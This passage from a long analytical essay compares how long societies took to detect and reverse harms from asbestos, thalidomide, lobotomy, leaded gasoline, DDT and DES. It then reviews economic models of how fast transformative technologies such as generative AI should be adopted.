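| Country | Estimated production, 2025 (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Russia | 310,000 |
| China | 250,000 |
| Kazakhstan | 250,000 |
| Brazil | 150,000 |

The Russian figure is probably much too low. A year earlier, the USGS (2025) estimated Russian output at 600,000 tonnes in both 2023 and 2024. *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* (Kazan-Allen, 2026) cites an informed source who, when asked about the apparent collapse, replied that newer data showed Russia producing at its usual level. The source is unnamed, but the reply fits the earlier estimates. If Russia produced 600,000 tonnes in 2025, the world total would be about 1.25 million. World consumption fell from about 2 million tonnes in 2000 to a fairly steady 1.1 to 1.4 million a year between 2015 and 2024.

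Most of this asbestos goes into cement pipes, roofing sheets and other building materials in Asia. Brazil mines it even though its Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that extracting, selling and using asbestos was unconstitutional, and upheld that ruling in 2023. In 2024 the state of Goiás, where the mine is, gave the industry five years to stop. That period starts only when the mining company and the state agree on a plan to close the mine, which they had not done by the end of September 2025.

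### Disease after a ban

A ban cannot help people who have already inhaled the fibres. Someone first exposed in 1998, just before Britain's ban took effect, might develop mesothelioma in about 2038. Peto estimated in 1999 that the European Union would have about 250,000 mesothelioma cases over the following 35 years. Gee and Greenberg added lung cancer and asbestosis and gave a possible total of 250,000 to 400,000 deaths, an average of roughly 7,000 to 11,000 a year until the mid-2030s. In 2002, Kazan-Allen published an estimate of 500,000 deaths by 2029 in six West European countries alone.

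These figures are old forecasts, not counts of current deaths. Lung cancer is the main difficulty in counting deaths from asbestos, because a tumour caused by asbestos looks the same as one caused by smoking. In countries that increased their use of asbestos later than Europe did, deaths from mesothelioma should also peak later.

Asbestos left in buildings also exposes new people. A British surgeon who had never worked with asbestos died of mesothelioma at 47 because, as a student between 1966 and 1973, he had walked through hospital tunnels with damaged asbestos pipe insulation. Similar insulation remains in many buildings, and repairs or demolition can release its fibres decades after a ban.

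Workers also carried fibres home on their clothes. *Malignant pleural mesothelioma in Italy* describes 811 patients diagnosed between 1968 and 2008 in the shipbuilding area of Trieste and Monfalcone. Of the 94 women, 34 had cleaned the work clothes of relatives exposed to asbestos. *Compensation for environmental asbestos-related diseases in South Africa* (Ndlovu, teWater Naude and Murray, 2013) reports widespread contamination from poorly regulated mines. South African law compensates workers, but people who fell ill from living near the mines can claim only from two private trusts. Researchers in South Korea found more asbestosis among women living near abandoned mines than among women elsewhere, although some of the women may have processed asbestos at home.

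Reducing asbestos exposure eventually lowers deaths from mesothelioma. *Past and current asbestos exposure and future mesothelioma risks in Britain* reports that 184 in a million men born between 1940 and 1944 died of the disease before they were 50, compared with 35 in a million born between 1960 and 1964. The average number of amphibole fibres in their lungs fell by a similar proportion, from about 62 to 11 per milligram, and men born in the late 1980s had fewer than one. These measurements suggest that young people in Britain now inhale far less asbestos than their grandparents did, even though much of it remains in walls and ceilings. They are weaker evidence about the minority whose jobs involve cutting into those walls.

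### The three intervals

Experts accepted that asbestos caused asbestosis long before most of them accepted that it caused cancer, so the two harms need separate dates.

| Interval | Asbestosis | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lag, from the start of mining in 1879 | 51 years, to Merewether and Price in 1930 | 76 to 85 years, to Doll in 1955 or the acceptance of mesothelioma in 1964 |
| Reversal lag, to Sweden's near-total ban in 1986 or Germany's ban in 1993 | 56 to 63 years | 22 to 38 years |
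| Tail | At least 33 years, and not yet over in 2026 | At least 33 years, and not yet over in 2026 |

German factories were processing asbestos by 1871, and counting from then instead of 1879 would add eight years to each detection lag. Keeping the 1879 start but accepting the German verdict of 1943 as the detection of lung cancer would shorten the detection lag for that disease to 64 years and lengthen the reversal lag to between 43 and 50 years.

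The German date fits the definition of a reversal better because Sweden was a small market. Counting Sweden's 1973 ban on crocidolite would shorten the reversal lag for mesothelioma to only nine years, but most of the asbestos in use was chrysotile, which builders could still buy.

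## How long detection and reversal took, and why the times differ

The first major withdrawal or ban came four years after adoption for thalidomide and more than a century after adoption for asbestos. The table below gives the dates for all five technologies, with DDT split by use and asbestos by disease. Figures in brackets show the effect of using a different detection date.

| Technology | Adoption | First warning | Detection | First withdrawal or ban | End of use | Detection lag | Reversal lag | Tail |
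|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | 1957 | June 1961 | Nov. 1961 (mid-1962) | Nov. 1961, West Germany | 1962 or 1963, as a sedative | 4 years (almost 5) | 10 days (minus 8 months) | Up to 2 years |
| Lobotomy | 1936 to 1942 | 1936 | 1947 (1958 to 1964) | 1950, Soviet Union | 1967 or later | 5 to 11 years (16 to 28) | 3 years (minus 8 to minus 14) | At least 17 years |
| Leaded gasoline | 1923 | 1922 | 1979 (1965) | 1986, Japan | 2021, for road vehicles | 56 years (42) | 7 years (21) | 35 years |
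| DDT in farming | 1945 | 1946 | 1967 to 1969 | End of 1972, United States | 2004, in law | 22 to 24 years | 3 to 5 years | 31 years |
| DDT in disease control | 1943 to 1944 | 1946 | 1967 to 1969 | 1996, South Africa, until 2000 | Continues | 23 to 25 years | 27 to 29 years | Not over |
| Asbestos: asbestosis | 1879 | 1898 | 1930 | 1986, Sweden, or 1993, Germany | Continues | 51 years | 56 to 63 years | At least 33 years |
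| Asbestos: cancer | 1879 | 1930s | 1955 to 1964 (1943) | 1986, Sweden, or 1993, Germany | Continues | 76 to 85 years (64) | 22 to 38 years (43 to 50) | At least 33 years |

Early warnings did not ensure quick bans. William Mansfield Clark warned about leaded gasoline before it went on sale, more than 60 years before any country banned it completely. William McBride warned about thalidomide only after it had been on sale for three and a half years, but it was withdrawn in West Germany within six months of his warning.

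The first ban came 4 years after adoption for thalidomide, 8 to 14 for lobotomy, 27 for DDT in farming, 63 for leaded gasoline and 107 to 114 for asbestos. These intervals do not depend on the disputed detection dates. The differences have at least eight plausible explanations, and five cases are too few to estimate how much each factor contributed. The cases can still show that a factor was unnecessary or not enough by itself.

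### Why some harms took longer to detect

Latency, the time between exposure and harm, sets a minimum for the detection lag, and in most of these cases that minimum was short. It accounts for about eight months of thalidomide's four-year lag and at most eight years of leaded gasoline's 56. Eggshells began to thin within about two years of DDT's general sale, and lobotomy changed patients within days. Asbestos cancers, which take 20 to 40 years to appear, are the only case in which latency accounts for as much as half of the lag. Latency more clearly affects how long new cases keep appearing after a ban, which was about eight months for thalidomide but is several decades for asbestos.

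A harm is easier to detect if it rarely occurs without the product. Suppose a product injures one user in 750. If the injury is otherwise almost unknown, a few cases in one hospital will raise suspicion. If it already affects one person in ten, the product raises the rate among users from 10 percent to about 10.13 percent. A study would then need roughly 800,000 users and as many non-users to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

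Thalidomide's limb defects (phocomelia) and the asbestos cancer mesothelioma were rare enough to stand out. A loss of four IQ points from leaded gasoline did not stand out, and neither did lung cancer from asbestos once smoking had made the disease common. Robins killed by DDT were easy to see, but it took a survey to establish that falcons were failing to breed. Lobotomy's effects were also easy to see, but doctors counted many of them as improvement rather than harm, which delayed detection.

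Harm was also easier to detect when some people remained unexposed, but only if someone compared them with those who had been exposed. Patients who had not been lobotomized lived on the same wards as those who had, yet researchers took more than a decade to publish a careful comparison. For thalidomide, researchers could compare countries that sold the drug with countries that did not. Leaded gasoline and DDT spread so widely that researchers had to compare heavier with lighter exposure, or the present with the past. For asbestos, Richard Doll and Irving Selikoff compared workers' deaths with national death rates, which others could have done decades earlier if anyone had kept track of the workers.

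Much of the decisive evidence came from records and collections kept for other reasons. For thalidomide, McBride had his hospital's case notes; for DDT, Derek Ratcliffe had hobby collectors' eggs; for lobotomy, Ashley Robin had Runwell's admission records; and for asbestos, Selikoff had a union's membership roll. Without these, each researcher would have had to start collecting data and wait for enough to accumulate.

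Early reassurance usually came from people with a stake in the technology. Grünenthal's own pharmacologists tested thalidomide, surgeons judged their own lobotomies, and Robert Kehoe and the asbestos companies' doctors worked for the industries they studied. But government biologists were testing DDT's effects on wildlife in the year it went on general sale. This may be one reason why DDT's harms took less than half as long to detect as those of leaded gasoline.

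But control over publication seems to have mattered more than who paid for the research. Turner Brothers asked Doll for his study of asbestos workers, and Kenneth McKenzie had performed lobotomies himself, yet both published unwelcome results. McKenzie reported that the operation did not get more patients out of hospital. By contrast, the Bureau of Mines, a public body, let the Ethyl Corporation approve its manuscripts on leaded gasoline.

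### Why some uses took longer to end

When evidence is incomplete, the time to reversal depends on whether sellers have to prove safety or critics have to prove harm. The burden was on the sellers of DDT, which was banned within five years of the main studies, but on the critics of leaded gasoline, which stayed on sale for decades. Officials in Düsseldorf moved to stop thalidomide sales without the conclusive proof that Grünenthal wanted. Lobotomists did not have to prove anything to any authority before they operated. The burden of proof cannot explain the 56 to 63 years between the detection of asbestosis and the asbestos bans, however, because the British government accepted by 1930 that the dust caused the disease.

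DDT provides the best evidence that having a substitute affects reversal. Cotton growers had other insecticides and lost DDT within five years of detection, while malaria programmes often had nothing as good and kept it. But even this comparison is flawed, because the case for a ban was also stronger in farming. The eggshell studies were evidence against spraying fields, which contaminates wildlife far more than spraying the inside walls of houses does.

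Reversal did not always require a substitute, and having one was not enough by itself. The Soviet Union banned lobotomy before chlorpromazine was available, and patients who gave up thalidomide could return to older sedatives or take none. Refiners knew other ways to stop engine knock in the 1920s, and builders could replace asbestos in many uses long before governments banned it. These substitutes made little difference until they became cheaper or someone powerful needed them, as General Motors needed unleaded fuel for its catalytic converters.

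Someone must also have the power to stop the use. Soviet officials had that power over lobotomy, but the American Surgeon General did not have it over leaded gasoline in 1925. The first broad bans on DDT, leaded gasoline and asbestos all came between 1972 and 1993, although their use began as far apart as 1879 and 1945. Most of the agencies and laws behind those bans were new. Asbestos may therefore have taken so long to ban partly because such institutions did not exist for most of its history, and a similar product introduced in 1960 might have stayed in use for less time.

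Authorities also tend to wait before acting. Andrews observes in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that American courts usually require evidence of harm before they offer a remedy, and that issues must usually attract headlines and organised advocates before legislators or agencies take them up. A newspaper story brought thalidomide to public attention, and a television film did the same for asbestos in Britain. Court cases can achieve a good deal even without a ban, as American compensation claims over asbestos did.

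Dependence on a technology explains how long its use continued after the first bans better than it explains when those bans came. People who took thalidomide could stop the same day, and its use continued for two years at most. Refineries depended on lead to make usable fuel, and mining regions depended on asbestos for work, so the use of both continued for more than thirty years. Lobotomy required little equipment, but crowded hospitals had come to rely on it to quiet their wards. Dependence on DDT weakened as insects became resistant to it.

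### Diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, provides a check on these explanations. Doctors gave it to pregnant women, as they did thalidomide, but its most notorious effect took about two decades to appear. The English chemist Charles Dodds made it in 1938. Fillion and Torny (2021), in *Like mother, like daughter, like granddaughter*, date its American use from 1941, while Zamora-León (2021), in *Are the Effects of DES Over?*, dates its use in pregnancy from 1938. It was prescribed to prevent miscarriage and, by one estimate, reached more than 10 million people worldwide.

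Warnings about DES, like those about leaded gasoline, came early. Studies of mice in the late 1930s found that DES could cause tumours in genital and breast tissue, and Dodds himself suggested that it might cause cancer in women. American regulators still approved it.

In April 1970 Arthur Herbst published six cases of clear cell adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the vagina or cervix, in women aged 15 to 22. Vaginal cancer mostly affects women over 50 and is usually of another type. The cases happened to come from the same hospital. According to the James Lind Library, one patient's mother suggested that DES, a drug she had taken while pregnant, might be responsible. Herbst's team established the link in a second paper in 1971, and that November the FDA warned doctors against giving DES to pregnant women.

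Detection therefore took 30 to 33 years, and reversal took less than one. *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) reports that most of the patients were diagnosed between the ages of 14 and 22. A girl born in 1942 would have reached those ages between 1956 and 1964, so latency accounts for half to three-quarters of the detection lag.

The cancer's rarity probably kept the lag from being longer. Only about one in 750 women exposed to the drug in the womb developed the cancer, according to *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*. Researchers recognised the drug's effects on fertility and premature birth later. Those problems have many other causes, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect a drug the patient's mother had taken.

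American regulators moved quickly after Herbst presented his evidence. They had the authority to act, and doctors could stop prescribing DES without new equipment. Doctors also needed no substitute, because DES did not prevent miscarriages. A randomised trial had shown this in 1953, but the doctors who prescribed the drug overlooked the result. Testing whether a drug prevents miscarriage takes only until the babies are born. If doctors had acted on the trial, they would have stopped using DES in pregnancy 18 years earlier, without knowing anything about cancer. Careful trials of lobotomy's benefits could likewise have ended the operation sooner, even among doctors who considered the damage to personality acceptable.

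The French authorities acted later, although they had access to the same evidence. Herbst presented his findings to French gynaecologists in 1972, but most leading specialists there refused to believe that the findings applied to their own patients. Janine Henry-Suchet, an obstetrician who had prescribed DES, called her patients back and wrote to members of the national college of obstetricians. She told Fillion and Torny that only three replied. French monitoring of side effects had grown out of poison centres, which dealt mainly with rapid reactions. The authorities responded only after doctors published the first French case in 1975. In 1976 the standard French drug directory stopped listing the prevention of miscarriage as a use of DES, and in 1977 it listed pregnancy as a reason not to prescribe the drug. Some other countries continued to use DES into the 1980s.

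### What correction needs

DES fits most of the explanations, and it adds a condition that is easy to miss, an early test of whether the technology works at all. Together the six technologies suggest this list:

| Condition | Speeds detection | Speeds reversal | Limits the damage left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting records of who used the technology and what happened to them | Yes | | Yes |
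| People, places or periods with less exposure | Yes | | |
| A way for patients, workers and other users to report what they notice | Yes | | |
| Investigators who can publish unwelcome results | Yes | Yes | |
| An early, fair test of the benefits | | Yes | |
| A body with the power to stop the use before proof is complete | | Yes | Yes |
| An affordable substitute | | Yes | Yes |
| A product that leaves little behind in bodies, buildings or soil | | | Yes |

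Records appear in two columns because they also help doctors find people who need care after a ban. In 2011, forty years after the American decision on DES, a French survey found that only half of doctors mentioned reproductive problems among the drug's effects, and many women whose mothers had taken it had years of trouble before anyone identified the cause.

The European Environment Agency drew twelve lessons from its 2001 histories, and several match this list, including long-term monitoring, scrutiny of claimed benefits as well as risks, comparison with alternatives and independent regulators. The agency also recommends using lay people's knowledge, which the mother in Herbst's study illustrates. This overlap supports the list only modestly, because the agency also studied asbestos and all its cases were harms that authorities had underestimated.

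### Evidence from 462 withdrawn medicines

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) studied a larger set of cases, all of them medicines, in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. They searched drug databases, regulators' websites and reference books for medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn for safety reasons, then looked for the first published report of the reaction that led to each withdrawal. Such a report may describe a single patient, so it is closer to a first warning than to detection.

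| Interval | Median, all 462 medicines | Middle half | Median, launched after 1960 | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 2 to 20 | 4 years | 1 to 10 |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years | 1 to 15 | 3 years | 0 to 8 |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 6 to 34 | 10 years | 3 to 19 |

By this measure thalidomide, at less than six months, was fast even for a medicine. Three-quarters of the 462 took a year or more.

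The evidence is less clear on whether the response to a first report has become faster. The median time from first report to withdrawal is lower for medicines launched after 1960, but Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent trend within that group. They also found that more than 80 percent of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half of the whole set, and interpret this as a sign of general improvement since thalidomide.

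Some of the improvement may be an illusion, because a recent medicine can be on the list only if it was withdrawn quickly. In a hypothetical example, ten drugs are launched in 1960 and ten in 1990. In each group, regulators withdraw one drug after 10 years, another after 20, and so on up to 100. A researcher who counts withdrawals in 2013 finds five from the 1960 group, after an average of 30 years, and two from the 1990 group, after an average of 15. Withdrawal appears to have become twice as fast, though both groups follow the same schedule. The same problem affects the interval from launch to first report, which Onakpoya and colleagues say has shortened, probably because of better monitoring. Monitoring has expanded since the 1960s, but their figures cannot measure how much time it has saved.

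Finding a harm early does not ensure a prompt response. Medicines whose harms were first reported soon after launch did not leave the market any sooner after that report than medicines whose harms were reported later.

The evidence behind the withdrawals also fits what the five cases suggest about rare and striking harms. In 330 of the 462 withdrawals, or 71 percent, the best evidence available was reports of individual patients or similarly weak studies. Only 33 rested on randomised trials or systematic reviews. Liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal. Reports of individual patients are suited to harms that a doctor can recognise as unusual. They were the main evidence for 85 percent of withdrawn medicines launched in the 1950s but only 35 percent of those launched between 2000 and 2008, though the later group contains only 26 products.

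Withdrawal in one country often did not lead to withdrawal elsewhere. Only 43 of the medicines left the market worldwide, while 179 left it in a single country. African countries withdrew fewer than countries on any other continent, and the World Health Organization has judged that 39 percent of African countries lack adequate capacity to regulate medicines. This is consistent with the idea that it matters whether a country has a body with the power to act. But Onakpoya and colleagues did not know where each medicine had been on sale, so some countries may not have withdrawn a medicine because they had never approved it.

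Medicines should be among the easiest products to correct. Doctors know who takes them, patients can usually stop at once, and most rich countries have had drug regulators for decades. Results for medicines may therefore be better than is usual for fuels or building materials.

### Harms missing from the record

People noticed the harm from all five technologies, and from all 462 medicines, and acted on it. This biases any conclusion drawn from them, because the comparison leaves out harms that nobody has noticed and those that people have noticed and decided to tolerate.

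Detection looks faster than it is because the averages leave out harms that nobody has noticed yet. A harm that researchers will first detect in 2060 is missing from today's averages, just as the hypothetical drugs due to be withdrawn 60 or more years after launch were missing from the 2013 count. The missing cases are likely to be those where detection is hardest, for example because the disease is slow and common, the whole population is exposed and there are no old records. PCBs were nearly such a case, since chemists found them only while looking for DDT.

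To show that a substitute or a strong regulator speeds reversal, a researcher would need to compare technologies that societies gave up with equally harmful ones that they kept. Cigarettes would be an obvious candidate for the second group, since they remain on sale in most countries long after scientists established that they cause lung cancer. A study of reversals alone has the same weakness as the early reports on lobotomy, which described only patients who had undergone the operation. The differences among the five cases and the contrast between DDT's two uses provide some evidence, but they cannot replace a proper comparison.

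Less than 2 percent of the new drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, according to figures cited by Onakpoya and colleagues. Most of the others are presumably safe enough to keep, but some may cause harm that nobody has found.

### False alarms

Faster reversal can do harm if authorities act against products that turn out to be harmless. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and accepted four. They counted a case only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning a probability of at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose that risk.

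| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The real risks include asbestos in schools, DDT and the use of DES to fatten cattle.

If only the real risks and the genuine false alarms count as settled, four of the 32 settled cases, or one in eight, were false alarms. If regulators had acted in all the uncertain cases and later research cleared a third of them, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 15.

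The required evidence also makes it hard for a case to count as a false alarm, because showing that a substance does some harm is much easier than showing that it does none. Hansen and Tickner themselves report that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. A harmless product could therefore stay in the uncertain group indefinitely.

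Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, raised a related objection to an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but argued that the researchers' criteria led them to label many uncertain risks as real. In some cases, he wrote, they had treated deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or taken a statistical association as proof of cause. They had also counted the lack of a known safe level as a reason to call a risk real. With such criteria, researchers could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why the study found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they stand by the conclusion that genuine false alarms are few.

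The definition leaves out decisions by companies as well. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, counts as an alarm without regulation, even though pregnant women lost it when its maker withdrew it in the face of lawsuits over birth defects. The count also excludes medicines that nobody developed because testing had become too expensive.

The four accepted cases show that a false alarm can be expensive and harmful. In 1976 the American government set aside $135 million for vaccine against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people were vaccinated, and some died because of it. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee did not openly discuss this option. Storing the vaccine would have let the government change its decision, but the vaccine might have reached people too late if the epidemic had come.

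Hansen and Tickner argue that false alarms do less lasting damage because authorities can quickly discover them. That was true of swine flu, since the end of the flu season showed that the alarm was false. A mistaken ban on a product is harder to discover because people stop using the product, so their continued good health can't show that it was safe. False alarms may therefore be missing from the record for much the same reason as undetected harms.

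The withdrawn medicines probably include mistakes of both kinds. When one country withdraws a drug because of a few case reports and its neighbours keep it, the first country may have given up a useful medicine, or the others may have left patients in danger. Local differences in disease and available treatments could justify some of these contradictory decisions, but they are unlikely to justify all 179.

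Authorities that can act before proof is complete are more likely to ban dangerous products, but also more likely to ban harmless ones. Better records, comparison groups and independent investigators avoid this trade-off because they help authorities tell dangerous products from harmless ones.

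## Whether slower adoption helps a society learn about harm

Slower adoption limits how many people are exposed while evidence of harm accumulates, but it can also delay that evidence. Which effect matters more depends partly on how fast use grows compared with how long the harm takes to appear.

### An illustration: 50 cases and an eight-month latency

In this invented example, a product harms 1 percent of its users eight months after they first use it, and doctors notice once they have seen 50 cases. Fifty cases imply 5,000 users, so doctors notice eight months after the 5,000th person starts. Other people keep starting during those eight months. In general:

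people exposed when doctors notice = (K ÷ p) × 2^(L ÷ d)

K is the number of cases needed, p is the share of users harmed, L is the latency and d is the time it takes for the number of people exposed to double. The table assumes 100 users at launch.

| Doubling time | Launch to detection | People exposed by then | People harmed, including those not yet ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 76 months | 7,900 | 79 |
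| 3 months | 25 months | 32,000 | 320 |
| 1 month | 14 months | 1.28 million | 12,800 |

If the number of users doubles every month instead of every year, doctors detect the harm about five years sooner, but by then 160 times as many people have used the product. Faster adoption brings the first cases sooner but does not shorten the eight-month latency, during which the number of people exposed doubles eight times instead of less than once. If the authorities then take six months to stop sales, the gap widens, with about 11,000 people exposed under yearly doubling and 82 million under monthly doubling.

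Better monitoring helps too, but growth can easily cancel the benefit. If doctors needed three cases instead of 50 to recognize the harm, the number of people exposed under monthly doubling would fall from 1.28 million to about 77,000. Slowing growth to one doubling every two months would reduce exposure almost as much, even without better monitoring.

The formula fails when it gives more users than there are people. With a latency of 30 years and yearly doubling, it gives more than five trillion. In practice, everyone who was ever going to use the product would have done so long before the fiftieth case, so a slightly slower rollout would protect nobody.

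The example also assumes that the harm is distinctive and that someone is counting cases. It leaves out the benefits people miss while they wait for the product.

To learn about the harm, doctors in the example need 5,000 people to use the product and eight months to pass. Finding out about a technology by using more of it is called *learning by doing*, and finding out more over time at a fixed level of use is called *learning by waiting*. Economists who have weighed the benefits of a new technology against its risks disagree about the best speed of adoption largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

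### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider a technology that every sector of the economy could adopt and that improves faster than the one it replaces. They have generative artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. The technology may turn out to do serious damage wherever firms use it, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors will be unable to go back to the old technology.

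Society learns only by waiting, and no news is good news. In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster is 20 percent at the start, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years the estimated chance falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent. A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being trapped:

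expected loss per year = chance of a disaster that year × chance of being trapped × cost of being trapped

Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting with the sectors where the damage would be smallest. In the example, output from the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if output from the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

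In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. In a sector where the damage would be three times output, the loss from being trapped at the outset would be, by the model's formula, about 193 times a year's output with the slower growth and 1,050 times with the faster growth. The model discounts the future at 4 percent a year, so damage that grows by 3.8 percent a year hardly shrinks in present value however distant it is. The benefits last just as long, so a short delay sacrifices only a small part of them.

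With the same numbers, the first sectors should adopt the faster technology after about nine years and the slower one after 18, because the faster one's advantage over the old technology builds up sooner. Adoption of the faster technology falls behind only later, when the sectors with more to lose are deciding.

The result also requires the damage to be large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for faster adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. Their *Online Appendix* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for damage that stays fixed as the technology improves. They think many of the feared dangers of AI grow with its capabilities, for instance because a system that writes better can produce more convincing disinformation. That is plausible for deliberate misuse but less clear for side effects, since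 a better sedative or a stronger fuel need not be more poisonous.

In this model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know a great deal about each sector. A simpler remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until more time has passed without a disaster.

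### Learning by doing

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects that waiting teaches little about harms that appear only when people use a technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) uses a two-period model. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible use that has taken place. The chance is 10 percent at a tenth of full use and 100 percent at full use.

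Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also does damage of 4 if the technology is harmful, and the chance of harm is 28 percent. The expected damage is 1.12, so a government that could learn nothing would refuse the technology. But if it can later withdraw a technology that proves harmful, it should allow full use at once. It expects to lose 0.12 in the first period and gain 0.72 in the second, because there is a 72 percent chance that the technology proves safe and stays. These numbers are illustrative and ignore discounting, but the argument follows Gans's reasoning.

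If nobody can undo adoption, immediate full use has an expected loss of 0.24 over the two periods. The best first step is about 43 percent of full use, which gives some chance of discovering the harm while limiting how much use becomes permanent. If the chance of harm is lower, at 20 percent, a government that could learn nothing would allow full use, but one that can learn should start with about two-thirds of full use.

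Gans compares learning by doing with what he calls lab learning, in which researchers can discover a harm without anyone adopting the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume lab learning. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best level of early use, compared with when no learning is possible. An optimistic government is one that would have adopted the technology anyway.

| How people learn | Adoption can be undone | Adoption cannot be undone |
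|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | More early use | Less if the government is optimistic, the same or more if it is pessimistic |
| In the laboratory | No change | Less if the government is optimistic, no change if it is pessimistic |

Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, says that a pause is useful for learning only if people can learn something during it. Laboratory tests are good at finding direct physical harms, such as those from drugs, but much worse at showing how students or workers will change their behaviour once a technology is widely used.

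Gans's policy advice is more cautious than the model's result for technologies that can be withdrawn. In a newspaper commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small experiments, continual research into consequences and ways to make adoption easier to undo. He cites leaded petrol as a harmful product that governments eventually banned. The first complete ban came 63 years after sales began, which is a reason not to assume that wide use will reveal a harm promptly.

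### A limit on how fast use can grow

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning from both heavier use and longer use. In the model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can stop scaling up but can't scale back down. The two kinds of learning need not be independent. Someone who has seen heavy use for a short time and light use for a long time may still miss a side effect that appears only after long, heavy use.

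The firm's interests differ from society's because it gains more than society does if the technology turns out well, or loses less if it turns out badly. The firm may also know things the regulator does not. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the rule that does best in the worst case, across all possibilities for what the firm knows and how eager it is.

The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator sets the maximum at the pace at which she would scale up the technology herself, given only what she knows. The firm may go more slowly without penalty. In each period, the regulator revises the limit based on what she has learned from the technology's use and the passage of time.

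This works because the firm is more eager than society to use the technology. If the firm chooses to stay below the limit, it probably has bad news or expects some, and society would want to hold back as well. The drawback of the guarantee is that the limit may stop a firm with good news from using the technology as widely as it should. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, under their assumptions, this is the only rule with such a guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

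Slower growth also gives people time to reduce the harm, for example by passing laws or developing safeguards. The model leaves out this benefit at first but can be extended to include it. Waiting can then be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything new.

They leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. Deciding where the limit should be is hard because it depends on latency. In the example of the 50 cases, suppose a regulator wants no more than 100,000 people exposed when doctors notice the harm. If the latency is eight months, use can double about every two months. If it is 30 years, as it may be for an asbestos cancer, use can double only about every seven years. If a new product does no visible harm in its first year, the regulator cannot tell which limit she needs.

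### Testing the assumptions against the five technologies

The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales of leaded gasoline in 1925. The pause delayed exposure by about a year, but people learned very little about the harm that mattered because nobody used the time to set up a study that could have found it.

People did not reliably learn more from wider use either. Merrell's American trials of thalidomide exposed thousands of people but revealed almost nothing, because the company did not follow up the participants. In Gans's model, exposing more people always raises the chance of discovering a harm. That assumption is reasonable for a malformation that is otherwise very rare, provided someone records who took the drug, but it is wrong for a harm with many other causes, such as a small loss of intelligence, because researchers can find it only by comparing exposed people with unexposed ones.

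For such a harm, how much a simple comparison of exposed and unexposed people can reveal in a population of fixed size depends on the share exposed multiplied by the share unexposed. It reveals the most when half the population uses the product. At 90 percent use, the amount falls to about a third of that maximum, and at 99 percent to 4 percent. By this measure, Americans passed the most informative level of use long before leaded fuel made up roughly 90 percent of the gasoline they bought. Slower adoption can therefore help a society learn from using a product, if it leaves some people unexposed for long enough.

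In all three models, irreversibility mainly means being unable to stop using the technology. In the historical cases, people could usually stop, although it sometimes took decades. They could not undo much of the harm, such as the malformations from thalidomide or the brain damage from lobotomy.

Gans's case for rapid adoption is weaker when injuries are permanent, because withdrawing the technology doesn't end the damage. In the example with a 28 percent chance of harm, early full use had an expected gain of 0.60, assuming withdrawal ended the damage. If people harmed in the first period continue to suffer the same damage in the second, early full use has an expected loss of 0.52.

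The same distinction weakens, for a different reason, the most surprising result in Acemoglu and Lensman, that a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly. They assume that a trapped sector stays trapped forever and that the damage keeps growing. If each trapped sector could instead escape after 30 years, ending the damage, and their other numbers stayed the same, full adoption should take about 30 years at the slower rate of growth and about 20 at the faster rate. The faster-improving technology should then spread sooner. Gradual adoption would still be best, but the case for slowing down because a technology is improving quickly depends heavily on damage that lasts far into the future.

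Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that companies often knew more than regulators, but evidence of harm did not always make companies more cautious. Grünenthal, for instance, did not slow down when doctors first reported nerve damage from thalidomide. A firm that expects to pay for little of the damage will expand the use of its product as fast as the limit allows.

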